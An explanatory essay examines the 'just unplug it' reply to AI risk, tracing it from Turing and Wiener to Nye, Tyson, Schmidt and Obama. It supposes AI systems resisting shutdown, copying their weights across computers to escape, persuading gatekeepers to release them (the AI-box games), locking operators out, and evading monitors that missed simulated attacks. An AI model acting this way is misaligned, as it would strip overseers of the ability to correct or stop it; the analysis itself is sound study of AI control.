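# "Just unplug it": public figures who dismissed AI risk by pointing to the off switch

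## What the off-switch reply claims and what it assumes

The off-switch reply is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) poses no serious danger because people can cut its power or stop the program. The American science educator Bill Nye gave a typical version in a video for the website Big Think, saying that if people can build a computer "smart enough to figure out that it needs to kill" them, "we can unplug it". Between 2014 and 2018, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, President Barack Obama and the software engineer Grady Booch made similar remarks. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described "we can always just switch it off" as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers.

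The warnings that draw this response concern humanity as a whole, rather than biased software or lost jobs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. They argue that none of these requires a conscious or hostile machine. A badly specified goal, a careless company or a malicious user could start the trouble. This matters for the off switch because a system that does damage while doing an ordinary task may seem to be working for a long time, which makes it harder to recognise as a threat than a machine that sets out to kill people.

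### The argument written out

The reply usually takes one sentence. As an argument with premises and a conclusion it runs like this:

1. Every AI system runs on computers, and computers need electricity.
2. People control the computers and the electricity.
3. So people can stop any AI system that becomes dangerous.
4. People will stop it before it does serious harm.
5. Therefore AI poses no serious danger.

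Nobody disputes that computers need electricity. The difficulty lies in moving from control over power supplies in general to the ability to stop one particular system, and then from that ability to actually using it in time. Sienicki and Sienicki speak of a "shutdown assumption": people identify the danger early enough, it sits in parts of the system they can get at, and they can stop it without creating a worse hazard. Dividing the matter a little more finely gives five assumptions:

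- people notice the danger in time;
- they can reach every copy;
- nothing prevents them from acting or talks them out of it;
- they are willing to bear the cost;
- they all act together.

The reply works only if all five assumptions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, to use an invented number, and they were independent, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. But they are not independent, because a system whose danger people discover late has had more time to spread and gain customers who rely on it.

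However, the failure of one assumption does not amount to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a global disaster needs its own evidence, and that people may recover from harm they failed to prevent. AI might also turn out harmless for reasons unrelated to switches. A failed assumption only means that the off switch no longer gives us a reason to dismiss AI risk.

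### Weights, copies and data centres

A few facts about hardware explain why both sides of this dispute find their view obvious.

A current AI model is physically a file of numbers called weights. CFG's *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a think-tank report on freely downloadable models, explains that the weights define the model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Developers set them through training, which means running enormous amounts of text and other material through the model and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. The file can then be copied like any other, and anyone who copies it to suitable computers can run the same model there.

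The file is also fairly small. Kimi K2.6, the most capable openly available model on the research group Epoch AI's index in May 2026, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, they take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A common portable drive holds about twice that.

Many users can share one copy of a model's weights. A rack of chips loads the weights into memory once and then works on many conversations at the same time, because each pass through the weights can advance all of them. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 becomes more productive as users are added, up to about 870 at a time if their requests are short, or about 130 if each request contains 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using computers and other tools, can share weights in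 the same way, so one copy can work on hundreds of unrelated jobs at once. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though at that time only for a narrow set of tasks.

Hardware ties a large model to a place. The weights of Kimi K2.6 fill the memory of nearly three of those Nvidia chips. Serving a million people at once would take more than a thousand racks, even with short requests, and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Companies therefore put the chips in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest it tracked in November 2026 was a site at New Carlisle that serves the AI company Anthropic and is part of Amazon's building programme.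 The site had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Whether unplugging an AI seems easy depends on whether someone pictures the building it runs in or the file that contains its weights. Cutting the power to the New Carlisle data center would stop everything running there, but it would not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

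### The five assumptions

Noticing in time means noticing while a shutdown would still prevent the harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how this could work at OpenAI: one AI monitors the written reasoning of another and alerts staff to apparent danger, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This could fail if, as the website If Anyone Builds It (a companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) suggests, an AI is clever enough to escape before anyone knows there is a problem. Monitors can also simply miss an attack. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, they missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that a catastrophe might unfold faster than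 people can decide how to respond.

Whether people can reach every copy of an AI depends on where the copies are. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI is technically fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres. If it has spread across personal computers, shutting it down would be much harder, and tracking it down might be impossible. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND makes a similar distinction in an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), where he calls a local cut-off "technically trivial" but says a worldwide one would be "almost impossible".

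Hardware limits give the off-switch reply some support. Few home computers have the memory for a trillion-weight model, and Epoch AI finds large data centres with satellite images and building permits, so a government could presumably find them too. But Epoch AI also notes that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find and may add up to a significant amount of power. And as *Beyond the Binary* points out, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

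The reply also assumes that people who have found the system and can reach it will still be able to use the switch, and will still want to. Critics such as Russell concentrate on this assumption, arguing that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. The assumption could hold if the switch is outside the system's reach. A Salesforce product applies this idea by blocking the credentials an agent needs for its work, and the company says it keeps blocking them even if the agent tries to get around the order. The assumption could fail if an agent had the administrator's rights needed to lock its operators out, or if the agent, or a manager with a launch date to meet, persuaded the engineer on duty that the alarm was a mistake.

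The reply also assumes that people would accept the consequences of a shutdown. A company that suspends one experimental agent loses an afternoon's work, and few managers would hesitate to do it. But if AI ran the power grid, the communication networks and the financial system, a shutdown might itself disrupt civilisation, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns in a section on why people can't "just unplug it". Long before then, many people would have a stake in keeping a system on. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares them to the people invested in Bitcoin or in illegal websites, which no government has managed to shut down for good.

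Vermeer thinks companies have an incentive not to use an off switch, even where one is easy to build, because stopping a system loses them money and helps their competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, says in Hall's article that those in charge may also have to decide before they have all the information. A shutdown over a false alarm is as expensive as a necessary one, and after two or three false alarms, the next shutdown is harder to order.

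Acting together matters once more than one company or country has a dangerous system. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid authorisation, and acting together could work if governments agreed on common hardware controls like these. It could fail if each country reasons that its own restraint would change nothing. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the British government's rejection of calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The objection in its headline is an example of this reasoning, that systems built in the United States would overrun Britain anyway. The objection has some merit, because a switch that stops only the most cautious developer may leave the danger unchanged.

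### Three claims that people run together

Talk of unplugging AI covers three claims, and only one of them dismisses a future risk.

The off-switch reply is "There is no danger, because we can unplug it." It covers systems that nobody has built yet, including superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The five assumptions therefore have to hold for those systems too. Anyone who accepts the reply has no reason to spend money or effort preparing for a loss of control.

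Arguing that AI is dangerous and so needs an off switch leads to the opposite policy from saying "just unplug it". A kill switch is a built-in mechanism, or a legal power, to shut an AI system down in an emergency, and anyone who demands one concedes that the existing ways to turn AI off may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, calls for an "Off Switch" made up of technology, law and institutions that would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government or the UN Security Council, halt dangerous AI work everywhere, perhaps for decades. Most of this does not exist, and more modest designs are also only proposals. Nitzberg suggests that each data-centre chip could wait for a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrives, but he calls the AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality".

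"We can still unplug it today" is a claim about the present, so someone who is very worried about AI can make it without contradiction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and that the severe scenarios would require substantially greater capabilities than AI systems then had. Vermeer said in September that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Both statements are compatible with serious concern about later systems, but they need checking again whenever more capable models appear.

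The three claims can be worded almost identically, and a speaker may move from one to another within a minute, as Nye does. His line about unplugging the murderous computer dismisses the risk, but a little later he says that "we still control electricity", which is a statement about the present. Readers can tell the claims apart by the conclusion the speaker draws: that nobody needs to worry, that somebody should build something, or only that the situation is under control for now.

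### How much a short remark can prove

Much of the evidence about who believed what is a sentence or two from an interview, and such sentences change as people repeat them. Big Think introduced its own video of Nye by saying he believes people will "always" be able to pull the plug. The word does not occur in the transcript, and it turns a loose remark into a prediction about all future machines. IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* (2016) reports him as saying that if we build robots that want to kill us, we can "just" unplug them. Nye spoke of a computer, not robots, and did not say "just". A transcript, a recording or the speaker's own text is therefore better evidence than a summary.

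Axios quotes President Donald Trump as saying, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." The remark is a joke and shouldn't be read as a description of a device. It still matters because he introduced it by saying that people will always have something to stop the machines, which a listener may well take seriously.

A single offhand remark is also weak evidence of a settled position. Nye spent much of the same short talk on people without electricity or clean water, and he seems to be complaining at least as much about priorities as about the control of machines. Attributing a considered view to a speaker requires stronger evidence, such as a prepared text, the same claim on several occasions, or an answer to somebody who raised the objections.

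## Before 2014: the off switch in early arguments about thinking machines

Scientists discussed the off switch decades before Nye and Schmidt, some of them in prepared lectures and articles that leave less doubt about what they meant. Two of the best known, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, took thinking machines seriously and brought up the switch themselves. They had quite different reasons for thinking it didn't settle the matter.

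### Turing: a switch that works

Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave a talk on BBC Radio called *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). It was broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated that July. He argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate. If the brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program and enough storage would behave like a brain. He guessed that this would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the few then running, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

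Turing mentioned the off switch near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, while discussing why people dislike the idea of thinking machines. He wrote that such a machine might think better than we do. Even if people kept the machines in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which worries nobody because pigs and rats have lived alongside us for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

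Turing supposes that the switch works, but he is still troubled by the position of a species that has to keep superior machines subservient by cutting their power. This text therefore doesn't support citing him for the view that machines would escape human control.

In a passage of the talk that matters more for the off switch, Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century claim that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a computer does only what people order it to do, but he denied that they must know what their orders will lead to, any more than someone who plants a seed has to understand germination. If he was right, people could be in full command of a machine and still fail to foresee trouble.

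### Wiener: knowing when to press it

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) described what he saw as the opinion of the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can step in and change what it does at any time. He wanted to reject this opinion, which is close to the off-switch reply, "in its entirety".

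His argument is mostly about time. Machines already did some tasks far faster than people, without being more intelligent. We may eventually be able to work out what any machine is doing, but possibly long after it has finished, when our criticism is useless. In the same way, a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

Wiener's example of a machine surpassing its maker was a program that played checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that this style of programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its results.

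He then compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. Unlike a paralysed patient, who cannot move his muscles, this patient may have perfectly good muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information from them about his position. People in charge of the machine could be in a similar situation, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

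The danger does not require great speed or intelligence. Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though he could have stopped the machines at any time. His more alarming example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and has trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener wrote that since people might not be able to step in, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

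Wiener's argument challenges one of the five assumptions behind the off-switch reply, that people would notice the problem in time. It is strongest where the machine's action is quick and irreversible. It is weaker for the bottle factory, where a monthly check of the warehouse would have saved the owner. Better information partly answers Wiener, and AI companies now try to provide it through monitoring.

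### What Samuel's refutation rests on

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote the checkers program, and he objected to Wiener's use of it. He published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he argues that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and it can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel wrote that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic, or to believe that human will is an illusion.

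Samuel's reassurance differs from "just unplug it" because it rests on where a machine's goals come from, not on its power supply. It is a poor answer to the bottle factory, where the machine has no will and only carries out its owner's intention, yet the bottles still pile up. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". Russell's point about machines that have a reason to stay on concerns an intention of this kind.

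Samuel explained his view more fully to *Fortune* four years later. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program by then beat Samuel consistently. Samuel credited its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. He meant this as proof that the computer was not superior to man, but it is very close to Wiener's earlier point about time.

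Samuel's main claim was that teaching a machine to be intelligent requires more understanding than the machine will end up with. Programs might one day rewrite their own rules, or even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, so people would remain in charge. Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

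Burck backed this up with an estimate by others that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That figure does not fit the article's own description of the brain, since ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion. The total would reach a quintillion if every cell were connected to every other.

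The weakest part of Samuel's case today is his claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Developers now train models without writing out the rules those models follow. The same *Fortune* article describes a forerunner of this method, the Perceptron, built by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It learned to recognise letters and numbers as successful responses strengthened its connections. Turing's image of a seed fits this kind of training better than Samuel's image of a teacher who has to know more than the pupil.

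In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and an "almost paranoid obsession". Two more decades of useful computing without a disaster were reasonable evidence against anyone who had expected one by 1981, but Wiener had set no date. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952, partly because he believed they would remain far simpler than the brain, and that he had failed to foresee how quickly they would improve. That mistake had helped keep Wiener calm, so it is an odd criticism of his later fears.

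### When switching off becomes ruinous

Samuel's reassurance did not mention a plug, but J. Presper Eckert, co-inventor of the early electronic computer ENIAC, mentioned one in *Engine at the Door*, an episode of the television series *The Computer and the Mind of Man*. If somebody built a machine that could think like a person and reproduce itself, Eckert hoped the builder would have the presence of mind to "kick the plug out of the socket". The quotation comes from a programme listing, which is weaker evidence than a recording. Eckert also hoped, rather than promised, that the builder would act in time.

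A machine becomes harder to unplug as people come to rely on it. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years. Near the end of his life, in a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was that people would leave decisions to machines out of laziness or cowardice. He added that whether or not we use computers, "the fact that they are there to be used cannot be turned off". If a government shut down a particular computer, people would still know how to build another.

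By 1970 the off switch was familiar enough for a journalist to raise it as the obvious question. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about the robot Shakey, Darrach (1970) warned that disconnecting the computers of the day would instantly disrupt the telephone and power grids, the airlines and food distribution. Darrach also asked why people could not just unplug a computer that got out of hand. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and would have the United States at their mercy once its system was off.

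In his short answer, Minsky challenges two of the assumptions, that people will accept the harm a shutdown would cause and that rivals will act together. He and his colleague Seymour Papert also concluded that people should solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything a society needs to survive. The exact wording of these remarks is less certain, because Darrach gets Turing's first name wrong and Minsky later maintained that the magazine had misquoted him in the article's most famous forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years.

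The best-known version of the argument from dependence reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy quoted a prediction that people would depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto in 1995, and Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One of the bombs had seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

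Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for anyone to take over. He did not predict that machines would seize power or that people would deliberately hand it to them. His argument requires only that machines be useful, not that they resist being switched off, so it also applies to ordinary software that a bank or an airline cannot do without.

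"Suicide" is too strong for most cases, though. How much harm a shutdown does depends on what else can do the work. A hospital that keeps paper records and trained staff can switch off a system that a hospital without them cannot. So dependence is partly a choice, at least early on. Minsky and Papert's advice makes sense because keeping an alternative is much easier than rebuilding one in a crisis.

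### Locking the machine in

Another way to make sure a machine can still be switched off is to confine it, so that it can affect the world only through what it tells its keepers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued against this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

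At that ratio, the prisoner can do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. If the masters leave for an hour, the prisoner has 114 years to prepare for their return.

The masters could also use the difference in speed by running the machine for one second, which gives it about eleven and a half days to think, and then cutting the power while they study its answer for a month. Turing's "strategic moments" would suit this purpose well. A confined machine with little data may also plan badly, however fast it thinks. But pausing the machine wouldn't make its advice safe to follow. If it understood the subject much better than its masters did, they might be unable to tell a useful plan from one that also served to free it. Never following its advice would be much safer, but would leave little reason to build it.

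Vinge's prisoner could escape by persuading just one of its masters. The idea that an AI could talk its way out, which later changed the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's mind about the off switch, is difficult to test without such an AI. From 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried it with people in what he called the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, and someone who had said that no AI could persuade them to release it played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to exchange typed messages with him for at least two hours, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and could step out of character. Yudkowsky could not offer real-world bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into a technical release did not count. Both sides agreed to keep the conversation secret and publish only the result.

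Yudkowsky reported five games. The gatekeepers in the first two let him out, and both confirmed it publicly. He then played three more against people who had offered thousands of dollars as stakes, winning one and losing two, and stopped there.

Gatekeepers lost three of the five games, although they could have won by typing "no" for two hours. This suggests that a determined person can sometimes talk another out of a firm intention using text alone, and Yudkowsky argued that a more intelligent machine should do better. But without the transcripts, nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. The winning argument might have worked on a guard with a dangerous machine, or only in a game, for example by convincing the gatekeeper that a surprising result would make the public take AI risk more seriously. Nothing dangerous got out when a gatekeeper gave in. The other two games show that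 some people do keep saying no, but five games with volunteers are far too few to estimate how often real guards would give in.

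## The dismissals of 2014 to 2018: Nye, Tyson, Schmidt, Obama and Booch

Yudkowsky found his first gatekeepers on a mailing list, and for years few people outside such circles followed the argument. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe us out in pursuit of its goals. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* reports that Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC the same year that AI could end mankind. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, read Bostrom's book and tweeted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Interviewers and audiences began asking other famous people about these warnings. Many had to answer on the spot, and "we can unplug it" is short, easy to understand and likely to get a laugh.

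### Nye and the coal

Nye worked as an engineer on Boeing's 747 before he became famous for explaining science on television. The earliest of his statements collected here comes from *Cosmic Queries*, part of Tyson's podcast StarTalk, where he was a guest helping to answer listeners' questions about rockets. One listener asked whether quantum computers could change AI and "lead to a robot uprising". Nye replied that he was all for computers as smart as people, but that computers run on electricity and "right now, someone literally has to shovel the coal". He said he would welcome the uprising as long as there was an infinite supply of electricity.

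Simons (2015) announced the episode on the show's website for 8 February 2015. The conversation was probably recorded a few weeks earlier. Nye says the crash of a Virgin Galactic spaceplane on 31 October 2014 happened "the other day", and the group also discusses the Philae probe, which landed on a comet on 12 November. This puts the recording within months of the publication of Bostrom's book.

The transcript does not label the speakers, but Raw Story attributed the lines about coal to Nye and the objections to Tyson. Tyson said that the machines would control the power grid and were "not going to wait for you to plug them in". Nye asked again who would shovel the coal. Tyson answered that the machines would invent a version of themselves to do it. He also saw nothing odd in robots needing a source of energy, since people have to eat three times a day.

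Power stations have moved coal by conveyor belt for decades, but Nye has a point if "shovelling" stands for all the work that keeps electricity flowing. People mine the fuel, repair the turbines and replace failed transformers. A machine that killed these people would soon lose power, unless it had other machines to do their work. This argument is better than "just unplug it" in one respect, because nobody has to find the dangerous computer first.

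However, depending on workers gives a machine a reason to keep them working, not a reason to be harmless. Tyson's comparison with food illustrates this, since every army in history has depended on farmers and armies still do harm. Withholding electricity to stop one AI system would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps on the same grid. Nye's argument therefore works only if people accept enormous disruption and power workers everywhere act together.

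When Tyson pressed him, Nye argued instead that an uprising was a long way off, and he imagined robots arriving in western China and finding nowhere to plug in. Tyson rejected Nye's first reason for being calm, but he agreed about the timing and was fairly calm himself. He said an uprising did not sound "impending" to him, and he called the belief that one was close "the perfect set up for a cult".

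Nye made the unplugging argument in his 2016 video for Big Think, though he was not answering a specific warning. He began with two films about dangerous machines, *Ex Machina* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, then discussed automation that people already trust, including airport trains, sewer valves and the autopilots he had worked on almost 40 years earlier. If we unplug the trains or the valves, he said, "the thing will stop".

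*Colossus* is an odd choice for this argument. In the film, the designers seal a defence computer inside a mountain with its own nuclear reactor. When the government cuts its connection to its Soviet counterpart, the two machines fire missiles to make people restore the link. The film isn't evidence about real computers, but it does describe a case in which people know which machine is dangerous and still can't safely turn it off. The sewer valves raise a milder version of the same problem, because they will stop without power but a city needs its sewage to keep moving.

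Nye also said that two billion people had no electricity and were not concerned about a computer that crashes subway cars. The International Energy Agency estimated the number at the time to be about 1.2 billion. His point about priorities is reasonable, since clean water would help these people immediately, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. A disaster on the scale that Hawking described would kill people without electricity too.

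Nye brought up coal again in an interview with the podcast Singularity.FM. Inverse's *Bill Nye Disses Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Prediction* quotes him as saying that 2029 was 12 years away, which dates the interview to 2017. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human. Nye said "No! No" to that date and suggested that Kurzweil, who would be about 80 by then, had picked it because he hoped to move his brain into an electronic receptacle. Nye was not concerned, "because humans make the machines" and somebody eventually has to shovel the coal.

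By then Nye had made much the same case in three places over about two years, so it was more than an offhand remark. He believed that very capable machines are far away and, separately, that people would keep control of them because people build them and supply their power. If he was wrong about the date, only the second belief would be left as a reason not to worry. His point that "humans make the machines" is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960, and it doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where a machine causes trouble by doing what its maker told it to do.

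### Tyson and the shotgun

Although Tyson had told Nye that machines would control the grid, he also used the off-switch reply himself. In the last minutes of the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), a panel he moderated in New York on 13 February, he recalled publicly declaring himself "fearless of A.I." because if it got out of hand he could "just unplug it" or, "since this is America", shoot it. He told the story as an example of his own mistake, because a podcast had since changed his mind.

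The podcast was almost certainly a conversation between the writer Sam Harris and Yudkowsky. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, published a transcript. In it, Harris says that Tyson made the remark on an earlier episode of his show. According to Harris, Tyson said he would unplug the AI or take out a shotgun if it started "making too many paperclips". The paperclips come from Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a powerful machine with a worthless goal.

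Harris introduced the line with "he says things like", so he may have added the paperclips and the shotgun himself. Tyson's recollection confirms the unplugging and the shooting. Tyson said he had changed his mind two days before the debate, but he must have made the remark earlier than that, because Harris had already put it to Yudkowsky. Together, the two accounts establish what Tyson claimed, but not his exact words or the question he was answering.

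Tyson's remark about the gun imagined a machine in one place, within range of a person who had already decided to destroy it. Earlier in the same debate, John Giannandrea, who led Google's search and AI teams, had explained that AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, practised against itself "in the cloud with thousands of computers". Tyson joked that the cloud was "up there somewhere". A person with a shotgun would have trouble stopping a program running on that many computers, although a Google engineer could have shut it down remotely.

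So Tyson was assuming that either the AI's owner would cooperate or the AI would be confined to hardware he could reach, and that he would remain willing to shoot. He gave up the last assumption in 2018 because he had come to think that a more intelligent machine might persuade him to let it out.

### Schmidt's race to the last computer

At the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm in June 2016, someone asked Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, what he made of Hawking's and Musk's predictions, according to Business Insider. Schmidt first said that both men were brilliant, but that Hawking was "not a computer scientist" and Musk was a physicist. He added that Musk had invested in the research company OpenAI, which was promoting exactly the kind of AI under discussion.

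Neither of these points shows that the predictions were wrong. Turing was a computer scientist, and he expected machines that might think better than we do. A person who fears a technology may invest in it to influence how people build it.

Schmidt then described the scenario as one in which computers get so smart that they want to destroy us "due to some bug". Wouldn't people notice, he asked, and "start turning off the computers"? This was the ordinary off-switch reply, but Schmidt went on to describe how the AI would evade it. While people were turning off computers, the AI would be relocating itself to others, in a "mad race to the last computer", and then "we can't turn it off". He dismissed all of this as "a movie" and concluded: "The state of the earth currently does not support any of these scenarios."

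Schmidt begins by suggesting that people could stop a dangerous AI, then tells a story in which they fail. He drops the assumption that people can reach every copy, and he doesn't explain how they might win the race. Calling the story a movie doesn't show that it's implausible, because movies can depict plausible disasters. His dismissal therefore depends on his last sentence, especially the word "currently".

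That sentence was correct as a claim about 2016. Schmidt had given some of the reasons in March, in a public conversation at Columbia University with Steve Coll, its dean of journalism. *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016) reports his argument that AI was very good at solving problems, but only after people had done the hard work of defining them. AlphaGo had recently beaten a champion four games to one, after teams of people had spent two years programming it. The panellists in New York described similar limits two years later. Giannandrea said that Google's Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe unless somebody programmed it to. Ruchir Puri of IBM said a computer needed about 750 pictures of cats to recognise one, while his young daughters had needed only a single picture in a book.

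The escape was the least fanciful part of Schmidt's movie. Computer worms, simple programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had been spreading across the internet since 1988 and were often hard to remove. But in 2016 nobody had a program clever enough to plan an escape and then do something dangerous once it was free. A large AI model is also much bigger than a worm and needs far better hardware to run on, though copying it needn't take long. The weights of Kimi K2.6, at about 500 gigabytes, would pass through a ten-gigabit connection in under seven minutes. The outcome of Schmidt's race would depend mostly on how many suitable computers the AI could reach and how closely their owners were watching them.

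Hawking and Musk were talking about the future, so "not currently" was compatible with everything they had predicted, yet Schmidt offered it as a reason to dismiss them. A remark he had made in March may explain why he thought the present was a good enough guide. By Roberts's account, he said that AI had reached a huge computational roadblock. Researchers got past it within a few years, and anyone who had relied on Schmidt's answer would have needed to notice that its main premise was no longer true.

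Google's own researchers were less relaxed than Schmidt about the off switch. Business Insider ended its report by mentioning a recent paper on a "big red button" from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In this mathematical paper, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out how to keep a learning program from learning to avoid interruptions. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* also noted the contrast. It printed the same passage from Stockholm but credited Business Insider, so it is not independent evidence of what Schmidt said.

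The statement also depends on people noticing in time, which Schmidt presents as nearly self-evident, and on their acting together. He speaks of "the humans" as though they were one team. In a real race, some of the computers would belong to companies or governments that had not heard of the danger, did not believe in it, or thought others should shut down their computers first.

### Obama and the power cord

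Obama made the remark in an interview for *Wired*'s November 2016 issue, which he guest-edited. According to MIT News, he chose to talk about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. *Wired*'s editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, moderated the conversation at the White House, and the magazine published it online on 12 October. Dadich mentioned Musk's and Bostrom's concern that AI might outpace our ability to understand it.

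Obama took the question seriously. He distinguished general AI, which could do anything a person can, from specialised AI, which does one task, and thought specialised AI was the more immediate concern. He thought a program that could master Go might soon be followed by one that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange, and that whoever got it first could bring down the market. Someone might also give a program the single task of getting the nuclear codes and launching missiles. He had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, but to worry about hostile governments and groups breaking into computer systems.

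A little later, the conversation turned to general AI. Ito said that a few people gave it a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years. He thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama joked that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", and laughed. He added that right when you see it about to happen, you have to yank the electricity out of the wall.

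*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House's National Science and Technology Council released on the same day, is a fairer guide to his policy than this remark. The council concluded, without appealing to an off switch, that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for them was to deal with the risks people could already see.

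The joke still captures what an off switch requires, which is a visible moment when the danger is "about to happen" and a single cord to pull. Such a moment would be more plausible if Ito's breakthroughs arrived one at a time and in public. But a laboratory might keep a breakthrough secret, or fail to recognise it until the system was already in use, the situation Wiener had in mind when he wrote about not knowing when to turn a machine off.

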